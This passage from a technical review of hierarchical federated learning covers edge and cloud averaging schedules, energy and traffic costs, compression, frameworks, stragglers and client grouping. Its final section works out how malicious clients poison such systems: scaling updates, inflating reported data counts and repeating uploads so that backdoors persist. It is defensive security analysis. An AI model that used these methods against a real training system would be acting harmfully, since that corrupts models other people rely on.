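The time of 49,350 seconds for κ2 = 10 appears to be a mistake. Dividing each reported energy by the energy per cloud round gives a whole number of rounds, and multiplying that number by the time per round reproduces the other three reported times almost exactly. But for κ2 = 10, 71 rounds of 860 seconds come to about 61,000 seconds. The reported figure matches 71 rounds of 695 seconds, which is the time per round for κ2 = 5. With the corrected figure, the hierarchy cuts training time by 44% instead of 55%.

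| κ1 | κ2 | Cloud rounds | Uploads per client | Energy per client | Reported time | Recalculated time | Time if the far link were 100 times faster than the near link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 (flat) | 195 | 195 | 7,118 J | 109,800 s | 109,800 s | 45,500 s |
| 25 | 2 | 127 | 254 | 6,731 J | 75,760 s | 75,700 s | 33,800 s |
| 10 | 5 | 94 | 470 | 9,635 J | 65,330 s | 65,300 s | 34,300 s |
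| 5 | 10 | 71 | 710 | 13,135 J | 49,350 s | 61,100 s | 37,700 s |

Frequent edge averaging reduces the number of local steps from 9,750 to 3,550, so each client uses 1,420 joules on computation instead of 3,900. But each client also uploads 710 times instead of 195, which raises its radio energy from 3,218 joules to 11,715. With κ2 = 2, training is 31% faster than in the flat system and uses slightly less energy. Going from κ2 = 5 to κ2 = 10 cuts training time by only about 7% and uses 36% more energy, which is a poor trade-off for a phone.

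Over the whole run with κ2 = 10, the far link carries 8.3 GB instead of 228 GB, about 27 times less. Having fewer senders cuts the traffic by a factor of 10, and having fewer cloud rounds cuts it by a further factor of 2.7. Because there are fewer rounds, the hierarchy is cheaper as long as a near upload costs less than about 0.36 of a far one, up from 0.1.

Energy use need not rise when the model is small. For a handwritten-digit network with 21,840 parameters, and groups that each lacked half the digits, the time to 85% accuracy fell from 406 to 148 seconds as κ2 went from 1 to 10. Energy use changed little, from 30.8 to 28.9 joules, with a minimum of 26.9 at κ2 = 4. For this network, an upload uses less energy relative to a local step, and the number of cloud rounds fell further, by a factor of nearly four.

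The assumed speed of the cloud link matters more than any of this. Sending 23.4 MB in 330 seconds is a speed of 0.57 Mbit/s, which is very slow for a wired connection between a base station and a data centre. In the same year, Abad and colleagues instead assumed that the upper link, between small base stations and the macro base station, is 100 times faster than the link to the phones. The last column of the table applies that ratio to the training runs of Liu and colleagues. The best setting is then κ2 = 2, and the hierarchy is 26% faster than flat averaging every 50 steps. But with a cloud link that fast, an operator could also use flat averaging every 25 steps and get nearly the same result.

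### Near and far servers in practice

Wang and colleagues trained the models on a single machine with four graphics processors and added communication times measured between a device in a home and Amazon servers nearby and far away. For VGG-11, an image-recognition network, they report a round trip of 27.8 milliseconds to the near server and 291.8 milliseconds to the far one. The ratio of 10.5 is close to the tenfold delay that Liu and colleagues assumed.

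They split ten clients into two groups with no picture classes in common, which is a hard case for a hierarchy. The total time to reach 50% accuracy, averaged over ten runs, and the accuracy at the end of training were:

| Averaging | Time to 50% accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, every 5 steps | 674 s | 82.3% |
| Flat, every 10 steps | 690 s | 77.9% |
| Flat, every 50 steps | 944 s | 50.5% |
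| Edge every 5, cloud every 50 | 160 s | 78.5% |
| Edge every 10, cloud every 50 | 381 s | 69.6% |

The hierarchy reaches 50% accuracy about four times faster than the best flat system, but 50% is a low target. Flat averaging every 50 steps barely reaches it, so its time of 944 seconds mostly reflects how close 50% is to the highest accuracy it can achieve. An operator who needs 80% accuracy would have to choose flat averaging every 5 steps from this list, or try a hierarchy with shorter intervals.

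The absolute times also look wrong. For a smaller network, Wang and colleagues report 0.29 milliseconds to the near server. The layers they list add up to about 444,000 parameters, or 1.8 MB, and sending that much in 0.29 milliseconds requires about 49 Gbit/s, which is faster than any ordinary home connection. The times may be in the wrong unit or leave out part of the transfer. The ratio between the near and far times is more credible than either time. If real transfers take much longer than reported, computation time matters less, and the hierarchy's lead over flat averaging every 5 steps grows slightly.

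Averaging at the edge every 2 steps and in the cloud every 200 can match flat averaging every 10 steps. Over 200 steps, this hierarchy makes one cloud exchange instead of 20, a 95% reduction, but adds 100 edge exchanges. With the VGG-11 times, communication takes 3.1 seconds instead of 5.8, or 47% less, although each client sends five times as many models.

### A shorter radio path

In the design of Abad and colleagues, the edge tier speeds up transmission from phones because each phone sends to a closer edge node instead of a macro base station up to 750 metres away. In their radio model, signal strength falls with distance to the power 2.8, so halving the distance makes the signal about seven times stronger. The phone can then send more bits per second at the same transmission power. This shortens training rounds, because a round can't finish until the slowest phone has transmitted, and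 in a flat system that is usually a phone at the boundary of the coverage area.

Abad and colleagues simulated 28 phones in seven cells, with the macro base station averaging the cells' models every 2, 4 or 6 steps. Final accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs was 90.3%, 90.5% and 91.0% respectively, compared with 89.2% in the flat system and 92.5% for training on all the data in one place. *Collaborative Learning over Wireless Networks* (2021) reports that, for the same network settings, the hierarchy reached its accuracy 5 to 7 times faster than the flat system. Both systems sent heavily compressed updates, and Abad and colleagues suspect that compression of the updates sent to the phones hurt the flat system most. They left non-IID data for later work, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence for cells whose users have different kinds of data.

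This saving is different from the one in the traffic formula. It occurs even when the cloud link is fast, but only for phones that would otherwise transmit over a long distance. A phone that already reaches the internet through a nearby base station or home router gains nothing from it.

### Choosing the two intervals for speed

In their later paper on quantization, Liu and colleagues worked out which κ1 and κ2 give the lowest error within a fixed training time. K cloud rounds take

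T = K(κ1κ2·D_comp + κ2·D_near + D_far)

where D_comp is the time for one local step, and D_near and D_far are the times for one transfer over each link. Per local step, the near link adds a delay of D_near/κ1 and the far link adds D_far/(κ1κ2). Longer intervals reduce these delays but increase the noise in the convergence bound. Balancing delay against noise for each link separately gives

κ2 = √[(D_far/D_near) × (1 − r)/r], with r = (1 + q)L/N

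Here q measures the relative error from compressing the clients' updates and is zero without compression. The time per local step drops out because clients do the same amount of computation per step whatever the intervals are.

For 20 clients, 4 edge servers and a tenfold cloud delay, the formula gives √(10 × 4) ≈ 6.3, which Liu and colleagues round up to 7. For 50 clients and 5 edge servers it gives 9.5, close to the κ2 = 10 in the traffic example. If the cloud link is 100 times faster than the client-to-edge link, the result is 0.3, so the cloud server should average after every edge round. The best κ2 grows with the square root of the delay ratio, so making the cloud link four times slower doubles the best number of edge rounds per cloud round.

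The best κ1 depends on quantities an operator cannot easily know, such as the noise in the gradients. Liu and colleagues avoid needing these quantities by choosing a starting value and scaling it with the square root of the training loss. If κ1 starts at 100, it drops to 50 when the loss has fallen to a quarter of its initial value. Early in training, almost any local step helps, so frequent averaging would waste time, but later the noise matters more. If the step size also shrinks during training, the rule raises κ1 again to compensate. This schedule beat fixed intervals in their simulations, including those with non-IID data.

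The formula for κ2 assumes IID data, and groups with very different data need more frequent cloud averaging than it gives. It also leaves out battery use. With the 2019 energy figures, a client uses 0.4 + 16.5/κ1 joules per local step, or 3.7 joules at κ1 = 5 and 0.73 at κ1 = 50. An operator who wants to save battery power should therefore choose a larger κ1 than the time formula gives, unless the extra local steps use up the saving.

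### Sending smaller updates

The networks in these experiments had at most about 11 million parameters, which is small by current standards. The traffic ratios do not depend on the size of the model, but the load on the near link does. A model with one billion parameters is 2 GB at two bytes per parameter. One upload would take 47 minutes over the radio link in the 2019 simulation, and with κ2 = 10 each client would make ten uploads per cloud round. At that size, compression is more useful on the near link than on the far link, which carries only the edge servers' averages.

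**Quantization.** Liu and colleagues randomly rounded each number in a client's update to one of a few levels, so that the rounded value is correct on average. Using 8 bits per number instead of 32 shrinks an upload from 23.4 to 5.9 MB. In a simulation with 20 clients, 4 edge servers and IID data, accuracy was 89.3% with or without 8-bit rounding, at κ1 = 10 and κ2 = 25. At 4 bits it fell to 78.3%. Increasing κ1 to 125 and reducing κ2 to 2 raised it to 83.4%, with fewer than a tenth as many uploads. This is consistent with the earlier point that coarse rounding favours infrequent averaging.

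**Sparsification.** A client can also send only some of the numbers in its update. Liu and colleagues tested sending a random selection, scaled up so that it equals the full update on average. With 5% of the numbers, accuracy was again 89.3% at κ1 = 10. With about 1.5%, it was 68.1% at κ1 = 10 and 80.1% at κ1 = 125. Their theory predicts that infrequent edge averaging works better than frequent averaging once clients send less than 20% of the numbers, but in the experiments the switch came between 5% and 1.5%. With extremely non-IID data and 1.5% of the numbers, training failed at κ1 = 10 and κ1 = 50.

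Abad and colleagues select the largest numbers instead of random ones. Each client sends the top 1% and adds the rest to a running total. Small changes accumulate there until they are large enough to send, so they may arrive late but are not lost. The other three transfers (edge to client, edge to cloud and cloud to edge) each carry 10% of the numbers. The client's upload shrinks by less than a factor of 100 because the client must also send the position of each number. For a network with 11 million parameters, each position takes 24 bits in a simple encoding, so the upload shrinks by a factor of about 57.

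**Sign votes.** The most extreme form of rounding keeps one bit per number. Each client sends only the sign of each gradient entry, the server takes a majority vote on each entry, and all clients move their parameters in the winning direction. *SignSGD with Federated Voting* (2024), which gives some clients' votes more weight, reports 32 times less communication than full precision in flat learning. *One-Bit Over-the-Air Aggregation for Communication-Efficient Federated Edge Learning* (2020) points out that the result of the vote is also one bit per entry, so the return broadcast is equally small.

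The factor of 32 applies to one upload. In the basic scheme, clients vote after every local step, so 50 steps take 50 one-bit uploads, which together use more data than one full-precision upload. Compared with full-precision edge averaging every 5 steps, the scheme reduces uploaded data by a factor of 6.4.

In a hierarchy, the majority of group votes can also differ from the majority of all clients. For example, if nine clients are split into three groups, the first two groups might each vote two to one for plus while the third votes unanimously for minus. Two of the three groups then favour plus, but five of the nine clients favour minus. Edge servers can prevent this by forwarding the vote count, which for ten clients takes four bits per entry instead of one. *TIERSECAGG* (2026) describes hierarchical sign votes as well suited to sensors and other low-bandwidth devices, though its own contribution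 is a way to protect the votes.

**Over-the-air summation.** Radio signals on the same frequency add up at the receiver. If all clients transmit the same parameter at the same moment, with a signal strength proportional to its value, the edge server receives only the sum. *An Overview on Over-the-Air Federated Edge Learning* (2022) explains that each parameter then takes one use of the radio channel, however many clients transmit. With separate uploads, channel uses grow in proportion to the number of clients, so ten clients would need about ten times as many. Over-the-air summation therefore saves radio capacity, but each client still transmits every parameter.

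The signals must arrive at the same time and with matching strength, and distant clients are the hardest to match. To deal with this, Aygün, Kazemi and colleagues (2021) placed intermediate servers close to groups of phones in *Hierarchical Over-the-Air Federated Edge Learning*. Their hierarchy converged faster and performed better than flat over-the-air learning, both in theory and in experiments. In a follow-up, *Over-the-Air Federated Edge Learning with Hierarchical Clustering* (2022), the intermediate servers also transmit simultaneously to the top server.

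*Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (Azimi-Abarghouyi, Fischione and Huang, 2025) distinguishes systems by how they make the signals match. Devices can measure their own channel and adjust their power, the receiver can do the correction, or the system can adapt the averaging weights to the channel. In a hierarchy, neighbouring groups can also interfere with each other, so the 2026 overview by Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues suggests simultaneous transmission with interference control for crowded wireless groups, and ordinary digital transmission with compression for the upper layers.

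### When the tier does not pay

Compression also reduces traffic in a flat system. Suppose the 50 clients average every 50 steps without edge servers and send 5% of their numbers. The far link then carries about 59 MB per 50 steps, half as much as in the uncompressed hierarchy, and the near link carries 200 times less. The hierarchy would then be worthwhile only if it reached the target in fewer steps or with higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not test this flat system, but frequent edge averaging cut the number of steps by almost two thirds in their experiments, which suggests that the hierarchy might do so. An operator should compare the hierarchy with a compressed flat system before installing edge servers to save bandwidth.

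The number of clients per edge server limits the saving from fewer senders. This limit is a factor of 20 with 20 phones per base station, but only 4.3 in Wu's households.

If the far link is as fast as the near one, there is little reason to delay cloud averaging. The edge tier may still be worth having because it shortens the radio path or because the cloud server cannot handle all the clients at once. The same reasoning applies to each additional layer. Wang and colleagues tested a system with two layers of intermediate servers and assumed that the lower layer is twice as fast to reach as the upper one. They note that the additional layer is unnecessary if its servers take too long to reach.

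Edge servers can become overloaded too. Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues argue that a hierarchy moves bottlenecks to other layers rather than removing them. They recommend two-tier aggregation, at the edge and in the cloud, when edge servers are powerful but their connection to the cloud is weak.

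## Running the hierarchy with many clients and uneven networks

The time and traffic estimates so far assume that every client and edge server reports on schedule. In practice, phones lose power or leave Wi-Fi partway through a round, and some edge servers have slower connections than others. How to handle these problems depends on how many clients there are and on whether the edge servers train separate models or only add up updates.

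### Google's production system

Bonawitz and colleagues split the server side of Google's system into four kinds of process. Each learning problem, such as next-word prediction, has a Coordinator that schedules its rounds. Selectors accept connections from phones and choose which ones take part. For each task, the Coordinator starts a Master Aggregator, which starts as many Aggregators as the number of phones and the size of the updates require.

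In 2019 this system served about 10 million phones a day, with up to 10,000 active at once. A typical round used only a few hundred, because adding more brought diminishing returns. Training a keyboard model with 1.4 million parameters took 3,000 rounds over five days and used data from 1.5 million people, about 500 per round. A larger population therefore gives the server more phones to choose from but does little to speed up each round.

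Some rounds involve thousands of phones, and secure aggregation is one reason to divide them among several Aggregators. Some of the work it requires grows with the square of the number of participants. For 10,000 phones in one group, that work is proportional to 10,000², or 100 million. Splitting the phones into 50 groups of 200 reduces this to 50 × 200², or 2 million.

The Selectors can run close to users, which limits communication with a distant Coordinator. The Aggregators stay in data centres, where the system can start more of them when demand rises. The number of participating phones varies fourfold over a day for a mostly American population. The Aggregators keep updates only in memory, so there is no stored log of individual updates for an intruder to steal.

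Moving the Aggregators to base stations would achieve little. If 10 million phones were spread evenly over 10,000 base stations, a round of 500 phones would include on average one phone for every 20 stations, so an edge server would almost never have two updates to average. Edge averaging suits systems in which many clients in one place train at the same time.

Other large systems also combine updates on the server side. *Project Florida* (2023) and *LIFL* (2024) describe lower aggregators that pass their results to a top one. Meta's system, described in *Papaya* (2021), borrows Google's division of work but has only one Coordinator. Unlike Google's system, it can also train asynchronously, so the server updates the model without waiting for a whole group of clients.

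### What current frameworks offer

FLARE, an open-source framework from the chip maker NVIDIA, supports hierarchies directly. NVIDIA's *Hierarchical Communication and Clients* recommends direct connections for fewer than about 100 clients and a hierarchy for very large numbers, such as more than 1,000. FLARE separates two jobs that an edge server usually combines. Relays reduce the number of connections to the server, but the server still receives every client's result. Parent clients average their children's results, so the server also has less data to process. NVIDIA advises fewer than 100 connections below each relay, which is enough for two layers of relays to connect nearly a million clients.

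Phones and other small devices send their updates to the lowest clients in the tree, which act as the first aggregators. In NVIDIA's *Hierarchical FLARE*, a routing program uses each device's ID to assign it to one of these clients. A device always returns to the same aggregator, and all aggregators get roughly the same number of devices.

NVIDIA's *What’s New in FLARE v2.7.0* advertises this design for millions of devices. NVIDIA also reports that hospitals, national laboratories and financial institutions run FLARE in production, but this does not show that the hierarchy works at that scale, since a group of hospitals can manage with a few dozen direct connections. The 2.7 tool that generates a tree of relays and clients is only for prototypes on a single machine. NVIDIA's *What’s New in FLARE v2.8.0* lists new features for setting up and running the software across organisations, which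 should make real deployments easier.

Flower is another open-source framework. Additions in version 1.27, released in March, included a way to manage simulations on a local machine (Flower, 2026). AIoTwin's *Hierarchical Federated Learning*, from outside the project, presents a Flower extension that supports edge aggregation with local and global aggregators. *FLIGHT* (2026) describes a separate framework for multi-tier hierarchies and compares it with Flower. FLIGHT's hierarchy reduced communication overhead by more than 60%. The framework supported up to 2,048 devices at once, which was more than Flower could handle but about a fifth of the number of phones working at once in Google's system in 2019.

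### Language models trained across regions

The same two-level design can help one organisation train a language model on processors in several regions. Links between regions typically run at 0.1 to 10 Gbit/s, far slower than those inside a data centre. *HALoS* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025) places a local server in each region and a global server above them.

Each region has four workers, and each worker is a set of processors with a full copy of the model. A worker takes several training steps and sends the resulting change to its local server, which applies it immediately. After 32 changes, the local server sends the accumulated change to the global server, and its workers keep training while the message travels. When the new global model arrives, the local server moves its own model a quarter of the way towards it, because replacing the local model completely would discard the training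 done in the meantime.

Kim and colleagues measured how long different methods took to train a model with 410 million parameters to the same loss:

| Method | Time relative to HALoS | Tokens (word fragments) used |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo (flat, waits for the slowest worker) | 7.5 | 12.3 billion |
| DiLoCo with fewer steps for slower workers | 3.9 | 10.8 billion |
| Async-Local-SGD (flat, asynchronous) | 2.1 | 16.1 billion |
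| HALoS | 1.0 | 11.8 billion |

Much of the 7.5-fold gain comes from not waiting for slow workers. Giving slow workers fewer steps nearly halves DiLoCo's time, and flat asynchronous training nearly halves it again. The hierarchy and the other features of HALoS account for the remaining factor of about two. The fastest workers could be up to ten times as fast as the slowest, which favours asynchronous methods.

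Kim and colleagues trained the models but calculated these times from measured processor and network speeds, so HALoS has not been shown to work this fast on a real network. The main tests used IID data. In a test with non-IID data, they had to turn off the global server's momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Accuracy was 46.9% with momentum and 50.0% without it.

### Slow and missing clients

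In Google's system, an average of 6% to 10% of phones drop out of each round. Suppose an edge server has 20 clients and each has a 10% chance of dropping out, independently of the others. All 20 then report in only 12% of edge rounds, so a server that waits for everyone will usually be waiting for models that never arrive. It needs a deadline, after which it averages the models it has.

Google's server allows for dropouts by inviting 130% of the phones it needs and ignoring those that report late. To get 20 updates it would invite 26, and at least 20 would arrive about 99% of the time. A base station with only 20 clients has no spares. Small groups therefore have to average fewer updates or wait longer, a disadvantage compared with one server that can choose from the whole population.

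Deadlines also change whose data the model learns from. Google's system already excludes phones with less than 2 GB of memory, and people who rarely have unmetered wi-fi seldom take part. Bonawitz and colleagues tested finished models on live users to check for resulting harm and had not seen any. Excluding slow clients could do more damage in a small edge group, where one client may hold most of the examples of a class.

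Asynchronous training lets late clients contribute. FLARE 2.7 includes a version based on FedBuff, in which the server updates the model whenever a set number of client updates has arrived. A late update still has some value, but the client computed it from an older version of the model.

### Slow edge servers and stale models

In HierFAVG, one slow edge server delays every other group at each cloud averaging. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *HiFlash*, keep the edge rounds synchronous, since the near links are fast, but let each edge server report to the cloud whenever it is ready. The cloud server immediately computes

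w_new = (1 − α_τ) · w_old + α_τ · w_edge, with α_τ = α · v^τ

Here τ is the staleness of the edge model, the number of times the global model has changed since the edge server downloaded it. The factor v is below 1 and reduces the weight of stale models. In the experiments, α was 0.7 and v was 0.99.

With these settings, the latest edge model makes up most of the new global model. Suppose two edge servers train a model with one parameter. The best value is 0 for the first server's group and 10 for the second's, and each group trains all the way to its best value before reporting. If the first group reports twice as often as the second, and we ignore the small staleness discount, the global model cycles through 7.2, 2.2 and 0.6, which average 3.3. Synchronous averaging of equal groups would give 5. Real groups usually stop well short of their best values, so the swings are smaller, but faster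 edge servers still have more influence.

The discount does little to prevent this, since a model 16 versions old still gets a weight of 0.60 instead of 0.70. Limiting staleness has more effect. On handwritten digits, clients needed 530,000 passes over their data to reach 90% accuracy with no limit, but only 98,000 with a limit of two versions. A limit of zero would allow only one edge server to train at a time, so a strict limit saves computation but makes training take longer.

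HiFlash adjusts the limit on model staleness during training. Whenever an idle edge server requests to join, a reinforcement learning agent either sets how stale that server's model may become or refuses the request. The agent's reward falls as computation, communication and elapsed time increase, and the operator sets the weight of each.

Wu and colleagues simulated 100 clients and 10 edge servers. With CIFAR-10 photographs and one class per client, HiFlash reached 60% accuracy after 6,403 exchanges with the cloud server. This is 42% fewer than HierFAVG and 90% fewer than flat federated averaging, which works out at about 11,100 and 62,900 exchanges respectively. Some of the saving comes from how HiFlash chooses which clients share an edge server, rather than from asynchrony. In a test on handwritten digits, the basic version of HiFlash, without the learned limits, needed 28% fewer exchanges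 than HierFAVG.

These figures measure the number of exchanges rather than training time, although asynchronous training is mainly meant to save time. With two classes per client, HiFlash used 87% fewer exchanges than flat averaging on CIFAR-10, but its best accuracy was 2.1% lower.

### Assigning clients to edge servers

An operator who can choose the groups has to consider data mix, distance and load together. A similar data mix in every group usually reduces drift between edge models, but grouping clients by distance may put those with the same kind of data together. Grouping by speed alone, as some earlier methods do, keeps fast clients from waiting for slow ones but can give the groups very different data mixes.

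HiFlash gives each candidate client a cost:

cost = response time + λ × mismatch

The mismatch measures how far the group's data mix, including the candidate's data, is from an even mix of all classes. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no classes in common. Each edge server picks the client with the lowest cost. Picking one client at a time also keeps the groups roughly equal in size. If several edge servers pick the same client, it joins one of them at random.

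In the main experiments λ was 300, which gives far more weight to data than to distance. If an edge server has one client, whose pictures all belong to one of ten classes, the mismatch is 0.76. Adding a second client with the same class leaves the mismatch unchanged, but adding one with a different class lowers it to 0.61. That reduction outweighs about 44 seconds of extra delay. Sending the largest model in the simulation takes only 2 to 20 seconds, so the data mix decides almost every choice at this stage.

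Wu and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 77% to 65% when the total mismatch across edge servers rose from 0.4 to 1.9. The rule is limited in practice because it assumes that clients stay in place and that every class is equally common in the overall data, and it requires information about each client's labels. Wu and colleagues propose revealing only noisy group totals, but an edge server could compare the totals before and after a client joins, so the noise must be large enough to hide one client's contribution.

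FLARE's assignment by ID number needs no such information. If the IDs are unrelated to the data, this amounts to random grouping, which keeps the expected differences between groups small. Assignment by ID also balances the load, but it ignores distance unless an operator limits a routing program to nearby aggregators.

In HALoS, asynchronous training diverged when four regions with 2, 4, 4 and 6 workers had one local server each, because the uneven load made the servers progress at very different rates. When Kim and colleagues gave the larger regions more servers, so that each server had exactly two workers, training converged and was 1.7 times faster than Async-Local-SGD.

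Sometimes clients have to be grouped by location, and the groups have very different data. For this case, Bashir, Dagiuklas and Iqbal (2026), in *Fed-BAC*, train a separate network for each cluster of edge servers, along with a global network that all clusters share, and add the two networks' outputs. The cloud server assigns the edge servers to clusters. Each edge server also learns which of its clients are most useful and trains with 80% of them each round.

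On CIFAR-10 with moderately non-IID data, Fed-BAC reached 50% accuracy in 15 rounds, compared with 72 for HierFAVG. Each round used 1.6 times as much data on the near link because clients send two networks, but total traffic still fell by a factor of three. HierFAVG trains a single model for everyone, which is harder when the groups differ, so an operator who needs one common model cannot count on the same gain.

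### Clients in range of several edge servers

Mobile networks increasingly let a phone communicate with several base stations at once. *Hybrid Hierarchical Federated Learning over 5G/NextG Wireless Networking* uses these connections to carry information between groups. A client in range of several edge servers downloads all their models, averages them, trains the result and uploads it to each of those servers. The method divides the client's weight among the servers so that its data count only once.

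Suppose two edge servers have models with a single parameter, at 0 and 10. Each server has four clients of its own, and a ninth client is in range of both. If no client trains, the shared client submits 5, the average of the two models, to each server with half the usual weight. The models move to 0.56 and 9.44, so the gap shrinks by a ninth. After ten edge rounds, the gap would be 3.1, even if the edge servers never communicated with the cloud server.

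In a simulation with 57 clients, 15 of them in overlapping areas, the hybrid system converged up to twice as fast as an ordinary hierarchy. Two of the ten classes dominated the data at each edge server, so there was a lot of drift to correct. The shared clients help less when the groups have similar data.

A shared client can reach several base stations with a single upload, so the extra communication is mainly in the downloads. The base stations must send their models on separate frequencies, and each shared client receives several models instead of one. Shared clients also give an attacker a route into several groups.

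### When an edge server fails

If one of Google's Aggregators crashes, the round loses only the updates from the phones connected to that Aggregator. If a Master Aggregator fails, the Coordinator restarts the round, and if the Coordinator fails, the Selectors start a new Coordinator. Recovery is simple because the system saves a complete global model after every successful round.

An edge server in HierFAVG is harder to replace because its group trains a separate model between rounds of cloud averaging. With κ1 = 6 and κ2 = 10, a failure just before cloud averaging could erase 60 local steps of training by every client in the group. But clients receive the edge model after each edge round, so a replacement server could copy it from one of them, and only the current edge round would be lost. If the group cannot reconnect and has data for classes that other groups lack, the global model may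 gradually lose accuracy on those classes.

*Totoro+* deals with middle servers that fail often, such as gateways and routers belonging to different companies. Each application has its own tree, so many applications do not have to share one Coordinator. Every machine and every application has an ID number, and the machine whose ID is closest to the application's becomes the master at the top of that application's tree. Other machines join by sending requests towards the application's ID, and the machines that forward these requests become the branches. If each step can choose among about 16 directions, a request crosses a network of a million machines in about five steps.

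Parents in the tree send regular signals to their children. If the signals stop, the child asks to rejoin, and the network assigns it another parent. The master copies its state to two nearby machines in every round, so another machine can take over if the master fails. The system also learns which links are reliable or congested and changes the routes accordingly.

On 500 Amazon cloud servers, Totoro+ cut total training time by a factor of 1.2 to 14.0 compared with existing systems. These were real machines, but not the unreliable devices found at the edge of a network. Totoro+ can rearrange its trees without affecting the model, because the branches only combine updates on their way to the master. In HierFAVG, moving clients would change the grouping and therefore the training.

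### How many levels to use

Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues want the hierarchy to match the network. In their view, one layer of edge servers is often enough if clients are clustered around capable machines with a good connection to the cloud. More layers of averaging are worthwhile only if they differ in delay, reach or reliability.

Very large systems may still need extra layers to handle the number of connections. These layers can forward updates, as FLARE's relays do, or sum them, as Google's Aggregators do, so they don't have to increase the drift between models.

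## Poisoning by clients in a hierarchy

A client's poisoned update passes through two averages before it reaches the global model. The second average leaves the client's weight the same as in a flat system, and the extra uploads between cloud rounds can increase the client's influence. *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (Alqattan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) credits multi-level aggregation with softening the effect of outlying updates, but the unchanged weight does not support this.

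### A client's weight after two averages

Suppose 50 clients hold equal amounts of data, with ten under each of five edge servers. If one client adds a vector b to its honest update, its edge server's average moves by b/10. The cloud server averages the five edge models, so the global model moves by b/50. The client would have the same effect in flat federated learning, where it is one of 50. The factor 1/50 is the client's usual weight in HierFAVG, D_j/D.

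An average of averages is still a linear rule, so the proof by Blanchard and colleagues that a single client able to send any update can control the result also applies to a hierarchy. To replace the global model in one pass, the attacker has to multiply its update by 50, as in a flat system. Multiplying it by ten is enough to replace the model of its own edge server.

These weights are equal only if the cloud server weights each group by its data. If every edge server gets the same weight, clients in small groups count for more. With 43 heart monitors spread over ten home hubs, a monitor in a two-monitor home would have a weight of 1/20 instead of 1/43.

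Weighting by data has a different weakness, because clients can misreport how many examples they have. Suppose one of the 50 clients claims 50 times its real number. Its edge server gives it 50/59 of the edge average, or 85%. The edge server also reports the inflated total to the cloud server, which gives the group 59/99 of the global average, or 60%. The attacker therefore gets 50/99 of the global average, or about half, again the same share as in a flat system. If all five edge servers had equal weight, the attacker would get 17%.

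### Repeated uploads

A client in a hierarchy uploads κ2 times between cloud averagings. Suppose the attacker adds b every time and honest training does nothing to undo it. The first edge round moves the edge model by b/n. Every client in the group then starts from the shifted model, and the next edge round moves it by another b/n. After κ2 edge rounds and one cloud averaging,

global shift = κ2 · b/N

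With N = 50 and κ2 = 10, the attacker moves the global model by 0.2b. In a flat system that averages every κ1κ2 steps, the attacker uploads once in the same period and moves the global model by only 0.02b.

The tenfold difference comes from the number of uploads, not from the edge tier. A flat system that averages every κ1 steps also gives the attacker ten uploads and the same shift of 0.2b. The comparison also assumes the same b in every system. When clients average rarely, each honest update covers ten times as many local steps and its norm can be up to ten times as large, so an attacker could hide a larger b. The hierarchy helps the attacker most when uploads have a fixed size limit, for example if the operator clips them to the same norm regardless of the number of local steps.

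Repeated uploads also make model replacement less conspicuous. Suppose the attacker wants the model w* and submits it unscaled in every edge round, while honest clients return the model they received. Each edge round moves the edge model a tenth of the remaining distance to w*. After ten edge rounds, the edge model has moved 65% of the way, and the global model then moves 13% of the way. A single unscaled upload in a flat system moves the global model 2% of the way.

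In reality, honest training undoes some of the shift. Let ρ be the share of a shift that survives one edge round of honest training. If all clients have quadratic losses with the same curvature c, then ρ = (1 − ηc)^κ1. The shift after one cloud round becomes

(b/N)(1 − ρ^κ2)/(1 − ρ)

If the attack continues, the shift settles at (b/N)/(1 − ρ). With flat averaging every κ1κ2 steps it settles at (b/N)/(1 − ρ^κ2). For N = 50 and κ2 = 10, this gives:

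| Share surviving each edge round (ρ) | Hierarchy, one cloud round | Hierarchy, long run | Flat, one round | Flat, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2b | keeps growing | 0.02b | keeps growing |
| 0.9 | 0.13b | 0.2b | 0.02b | 0.031b |
| 0.5 | 0.04b | 0.04b | 0.02b | 0.02b |

When honest training corrects the model quickly, most of the attacker's extra uploads have little effect. The upload just before a cloud averaging has the most effect because honest clients have no time to correct it. With ρ = 0.9, only 39% of a shift from the first of the ten edge rounds remains at the cloud averaging.

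How much of the attacker's shift survives also depends on what it changes. If it makes the model worse on ordinary examples, honest gradients counteract it. Honest data may contain nothing that resembles a backdoor's trigger, so training on it is unlikely to remove the backdoor, and ρ can stay close to 1. Repeated uploads should therefore help backdoors more than untargeted attacks.

*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reports that backdoors in flat learning are less successful when honest clients use higher learning rates. The paper attributes this to larger honest updates, which count for more in the average, and to high learning rates helping the model generalise. In the formula above, a larger step size η also makes ρ smaller.

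In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) design untargeted attacks that choose each round's malicious updates to push the global model as far as possible against the direction in which it would otherwise move. They expect the deviations to add up over many rounds. In a hierarchy, such an attacker can push its edge model in this way κ2 times per cloud round.

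### Contaminated neighbours

In the example without correction, the attacker's edge model has moved by b at the end of the cloud round, five times as far as the global model moves after averaging. The other nine clients in the group followed the protocol, but they have been training from the shifted model, so their uploaded models contain the shift too. The attacker is easier to tell apart from its neighbours if the edge server compares only the changes since the start of the edge round.

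The cloud server receives only the group's average, which reduces a b added by one client to b/10. Averaging also shrinks random differences between clients, but only by a factor of about √10 if they are independent. Relative to these differences, the attack is about a third as large in the edge model as in the attacker's own upload, which makes it harder to detect.

An attacker who keeps adding b loses this advantage. Over ten edge rounds the shift grows tenfold, while random differences grow only by a factor of about √10 because they partly cancel. The group's model then stands out about as much as a single malicious upload would. But the cloud server cannot tell which of the ten clients is responsible, and with non-IID data a group's model can stand out even without an attack.

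### Experiments with two, three and four levels

Alqattan, Sun and colleagues tested these effects with 100 clients that learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or the CIFAR-10 photographs, all with non-IID data. They compared three architectures:

- a flat system
- a three-level system with 20 edge servers and five clients under each
- a four-level system with four more servers between the edge servers and the cloud server

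All servers used plain weighted averaging, and the cloud server averaged 20 times. One, five or ten clients were malicious. A model trained on all the data in one place served as a comparison.

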